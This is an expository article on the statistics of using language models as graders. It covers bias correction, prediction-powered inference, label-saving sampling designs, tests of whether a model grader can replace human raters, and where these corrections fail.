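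Raw pass rates can also put models in the wrong order. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used GPT-4's answers as the key for a multiple-choice test. They graded Claude Sonnet and several hypothetical versions of it, made by correcting some of its wrong answers. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, although 84% of GPT-4's answers were correct. A better model is right more often on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and it loses marks each time.

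### How wide is the margin?

Nobody knows a grader's error rates exactly, so people have to label a sample to estimate them. Suppose the grader marks 10,000 explanations and people label a random 200 of them. They find 120 valid explanations, of which the grader accepted 108, and 80 invalid ones, of which it accepted 32. The grader therefore accepted 90% of the valid explanations and 40% of the invalid ones, the same rates as before.

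The variance of the corrected rate is roughly

[0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + 0.60² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 120 + 0.40² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 80] / 0.50² ≈ 0.0031,

which gives a 95% margin of about 11 points. Nearly all of this comes from the second and third terms, the uncertainty in the two error rates, so grading another 10,000 explanations would hardly help.

The 0.50 at the end is the gap between the two acceptance rates, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts valid and invalid explanations equally often. Because the formula divides by J squared, a weak grader can make the corrected rate almost useless.

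In this example, the corrected estimate is worse than the estimate from the 200 human labels alone, which is 60% valid with a margin of only 7 points. The main advantage of the error-rate formula is that a developer could measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for other models without collecting new labels. That only works if the grader has the same error rates on every model's explanations.

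### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference gets more out of the same 200 labels. It takes the average model grade and adds the average difference between the human label and the model grade in the labelled subset:

estimate = average model grade + average of (human label − model grade).

People accepted 120 of the 200 and the grader accepted 140, so the average difference is −0.10. The estimate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, or 60%.

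This works because the labelled subset is random. On average, the model's grades are as high there as everywhere else, so they cancel out and leave the human average, whatever kind of mistakes the model makes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for samples of any size, meaning that it is right on average over many possible samples.

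With a poor grader, however, the differences can vary more than the human labels themselves, and then the method does harm. A later version, often called PPI++, therefore gives the model grades a weight, λ:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average model grade overall − average model grade in the labelled subset).

If the labelled subset happens to contain too many explanations that the grader likes, the second part pulls the estimate down. With n human labels and unlimited model grades, the variance is

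[Var(human) − 2λ × Cov(human, model) + λ² × Var(model)] / n.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(human, model) / Var(model), which gives

Var(human) × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between human labels and model grades. So n labels do the work of n / (1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.7, 300 labels do the work of 300 / 0.51, or about 590.

For the example with 200 labels and 10,000 model grades, where the correlation is about 0.53, the methods compare as follows:

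| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 70% | ±0.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 60% | ±10.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 60% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.56 | 60% | ±5.8 points |

The raw pass rate has by far the smallest margin and is the only wrong answer.

Published graders often have correlations below 0.7. For yes/no verdicts, ρ is the same as the Matthews coefficient, and the best open models reached 0.55 on CLEAR-3K's true statements. At that level, 300 labels combined with model grades give an estimate as precise as 430 labels alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of comparisons between chatbot answers. If each side won about half the time, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.37, and 300 labels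 would give the precision of about 350. To address this, the paper uses GPT-5.2's verdicts only on comparisons where a classifier predicts that it will agree with people.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimates how many of the top four results in a product search were relevant. With only 30 labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's grades for 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50, the same improvement as labelling 18 more queries. The grades cost $946, but grading 3,000 queries would have worked almost as well for about a twentieth of the price.

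### Why the saving is often less than half

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can more than halve the number of human labels needed. Here the model's accuracy is its validity rate, and the grader's accuracy is how often its verdicts are correct.

Suppose a model writes 100 explanations and 85 are valid, the rate GPT-4 reached on e-CARE. A grader that is also 85% accurate makes 15 mistakes. In the best case, it rejects all 15 invalid explanations and 15 valid ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Its correlation with the truth is then 0.64, and 300 human labels combined with its grades give as precise an estimate as 510 labels alone. In the worst case, it accepts everything and is still 85% accurate, but its grades add no information about which explanations are valid.

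The limit has several conditions:

- The verdicts are yes or no. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for graders that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- People label a random sample.
- The method is unbiased.
- The grader is right at least half the time, and no more often than the model.

The last condition matters most for explanations. If checking an explanation is easier than writing one, a grader may well be more accurate than the model. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. But graders will find it harder to be more accurate than the model as models improve. If 95% of a model's explanations are valid, a grader has to be right more than 95% of the time for the limit not to apply.

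In practice, the savings were usually below the limit, even with stronger graders. Dorner and colleagues used leading models of the time as graders on the multiple-choice test. The graders' yes/no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when the model being graded was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On a test of chatbot answers, GPT-4's verdicts came close to doubling the value of the labels for some models but never did.

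No one appears to have published a direct reply to the theorem, but several newer methods drop one of its conditions, either by choosing what people label or by accepting some bias.

### Choosing what people label

The simplest option is to let the grader sort the explanations before people see them. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using the scores to organise a simple sample for people to label, and adding other corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

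In the running example, people could label 140 of the explanations that the grader accepted and 60 of those it rejected, to match its pass rate of 70%. Suppose they find 108 valid explanations in the first group and 12 in the second. The validity rate is then

0.70 × 108/140 + 0.30 × 12/60 = 60%,

with a margin of about 5.8 points. This is as good as prediction-powered inference with the best weight, and it is easier to explain.

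Other methods send people more of the cases where the grader is uncertain. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that a random sample may use labels on explanations that the model already grades well. An active method might label 1 in 10 of the uncertain cases and 1 in 100 of the rest. It then counts each labelled uncertain case 10 times and each of the others 100 times to undo the imbalance. This can save labels if the grader's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes, but a confident mistake in the rarely sampled group would get a large weight and could change the result a lot.

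Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, choose labels for a different purpose, to estimate how well a grader's scores correlate with people's. Their method works as follows:

1. The grader and several other models score every text.
2. A program draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label.
3. It picks the subset where the grader's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set.
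4. People label that subset.

This method doesn't estimate a validity rate, but compared with a single random subset, it lowered the error of the estimated correlation by 18.7% on average and needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. Trying it carries little risk, because if the other models' scores were unrelated to people's, the chosen subset would be as good as a random one.

### Bounding the error rates and screening graders

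*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the labelled sample to set limits on the grader's error rates. In the running example, the grader accepted 32 of 80 invalid explanations, so the method would keep the grader's false-positive rate between about 34% and 46%. It then searches for the validity rate, and the error rates within those limits, that best fit all the human labels and model grades together.

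The limits stop a small sample from producing absurd error rates, but they introduce bias if the true rates lie outside them. Shen and colleagues report a squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods, roughly the improvement that 10% more labels would give. Setting separate limits for different levels of the grader's confidence lowered squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels.

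Screening is meant to reject bad graders before people label anything. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested five graders on responses from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared three local graders with two commercial ones, and checked whether any grader favoured its own model family. They found that some of the coach's responses were cut short, and that one commercial grader flagged made-up facts that the other graders missed.

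On six of seven criteria, two local graders agreed with the commercial ones about as well as the commercial ones agreed with each other. But DeShong and colleagues point out that graders can agree and still be wrong, and no dental expert has yet checked the scores. Screening graders for agreement can save experts from spending time on a broken one, but it can't provide the error rates needed to correct the grades.

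### Can a grader take a person's place?

Some researchers want to know whether they can stop collecting human labels altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this:

1. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, check whether the grader or that person is closer to the others' ratings. A tie counts for both.
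3. Test whether the grader comes out ahead overall. Because it is cheaper, it gets a head start, usually 10 percentage points against crowdworkers and 20 against experts.
4. Repeat this for each person, with an adjustment for running several tests.
5. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the people.

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used the test on answers to law exam questions. Three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. The grader used the lowest of the scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. Its score was closer than the first expert's to the other two experts' scores on 36 answers and further away on 14. The same comparison with each of the other experts favoured the grader by 34 to 16 and 37 to 13, so it passed easily without any head start.

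This is good evidence that the grader's scores are near the experts' consensus, but not that the consensus is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the ideal grader under their test gives the average of people's ratings. If all three experts overrate long answers, a grader has to overrate them too to do best on the test. The experts also differed by about two points on average, so one expert's score was not very hard to beat. The grading prompt relied on reference answers written by law professors, so the result doesn't show that the grader would do as well without them.

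The original test needs the same people to rate many of the same items, which often isn't possible with crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It replaces one randomly chosen human rating of each item with the model's and checks whether agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth, so if agreement among people is 0.60, it has to stay above 0.56 with the model included.

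Across 20 datasets and 18 models, a model passed in 71 of 201 cases. With the best of five prompts for each case, it passed in 95, although picking the best prompt afterwards may overstate how well the models do. Omar and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on the task, so a model's pass on law exams is weak evidence that it would pass on causal explanations. They advise against using the test when agreement among people is below 0.2, because people then share too little judgement for a model to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) also warns that combining people's ratings into one label can make graders seem as good as people, or better, when the people disagree.

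### A model as an extra rater

A compromise that seems cheaper is to count a model's rating as a vote alongside those of a few people. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the explanations of everyday matters that Brassard's later study also used. Five people had rated each explanation on several criteria.

The evidence for replacing human raters with models is mixed. Replacing one person's ratings with those of a strong model such as GPT-4o mostly left agreement unchanged or slightly higher, but GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the majority verdicts. The best model's correlation on each criterion ranged from 0.54 for spotting unnecessary information to 0.93 for judging whether the explanation contrasted the possible answers.

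Adding a model's vote raised the correlation with the five-person verdict only when there were one or two human raters, and then by no more than 0.02. With three human raters, it lowered the correlation slightly. Two people and a model reached a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for three people.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because the third person was one of the five whose votes made up the verdict. Still, the gains are so small that voting seems a poor use of model grades. A vote mixes the model's errors into the result, whereas prediction-powered inference measures those errors and subtracts them from the average. Brassard and colleagues recommend using models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

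### When the correction fails

All these corrections apply to averages. In the running example, a reader can't tell from the corrected rate of 60% which explanations to trust, and 23% of those the grader accepted are still invalid.

The average can also be wrong if the labelled sample differs from the rest. Suppose half the explanations are about physics and half about history, and 60% in each subject are valid. The grader accepts 90% of the valid ones in both subjects, but 20% of the invalid ones in physics and 60% in history. It passes 62% in physics, 78% in history and 70% overall. If people label only physics, the grader's pass rate appears to be 2 points too high, and subtracting 2 from 70 gives a corrected rate of 68%, when the true rate is 60%. More physics labels would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Divekar warns that the same can happen when the questions people ask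 change over time.

Pooling human labels from both subjects corrects the overall rate but not the comparison between subjects. Subtracting the average error of 10 points from each subject's rate gives 52% for physics and 68% for history, although the true rates are equal. Comparing the subjects requires estimating the error for each one from its own labels.

Error rates can vary between models too. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the grader, Youden's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

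| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Using the same error rates for every model made the raw result worse and showed the wrong model ahead, with high confidence. Prediction-powered inference, which used separate labels for each model, correctly showed which model was better but estimated its lead at about three times the true size. An unbiased method's errors average out over many samples, but the estimate from a single sample can still be misleading.

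Checking the error rates first would have given a clear warning in biology, but not in mathematics, where the difference between the graders' J values for the two models was consistent with chance. Using the same error rates for both models still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points in mathematics, when the true gap was only 0.3 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

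Finally, the human labels may be wrong. Every method here treats them as the truth, so at best it recovers the rate that the raters would have given if they had read everything. If raters accept every valid explanation and 15% of invalid ones, a true rate of 60% will look like 66%, and adding more model grades won't reveal the error. When an explanation could reasonably be judged either way, the rate being estimated also depends on the raters' instructions.

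Experts can correct lay raters the same way people correct a model. If experts check a random subset of the lay labels, we can adjust the rest by the average difference between the expert and lay labels. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies here too, so if the lay raters are no more accurate than the model, their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.
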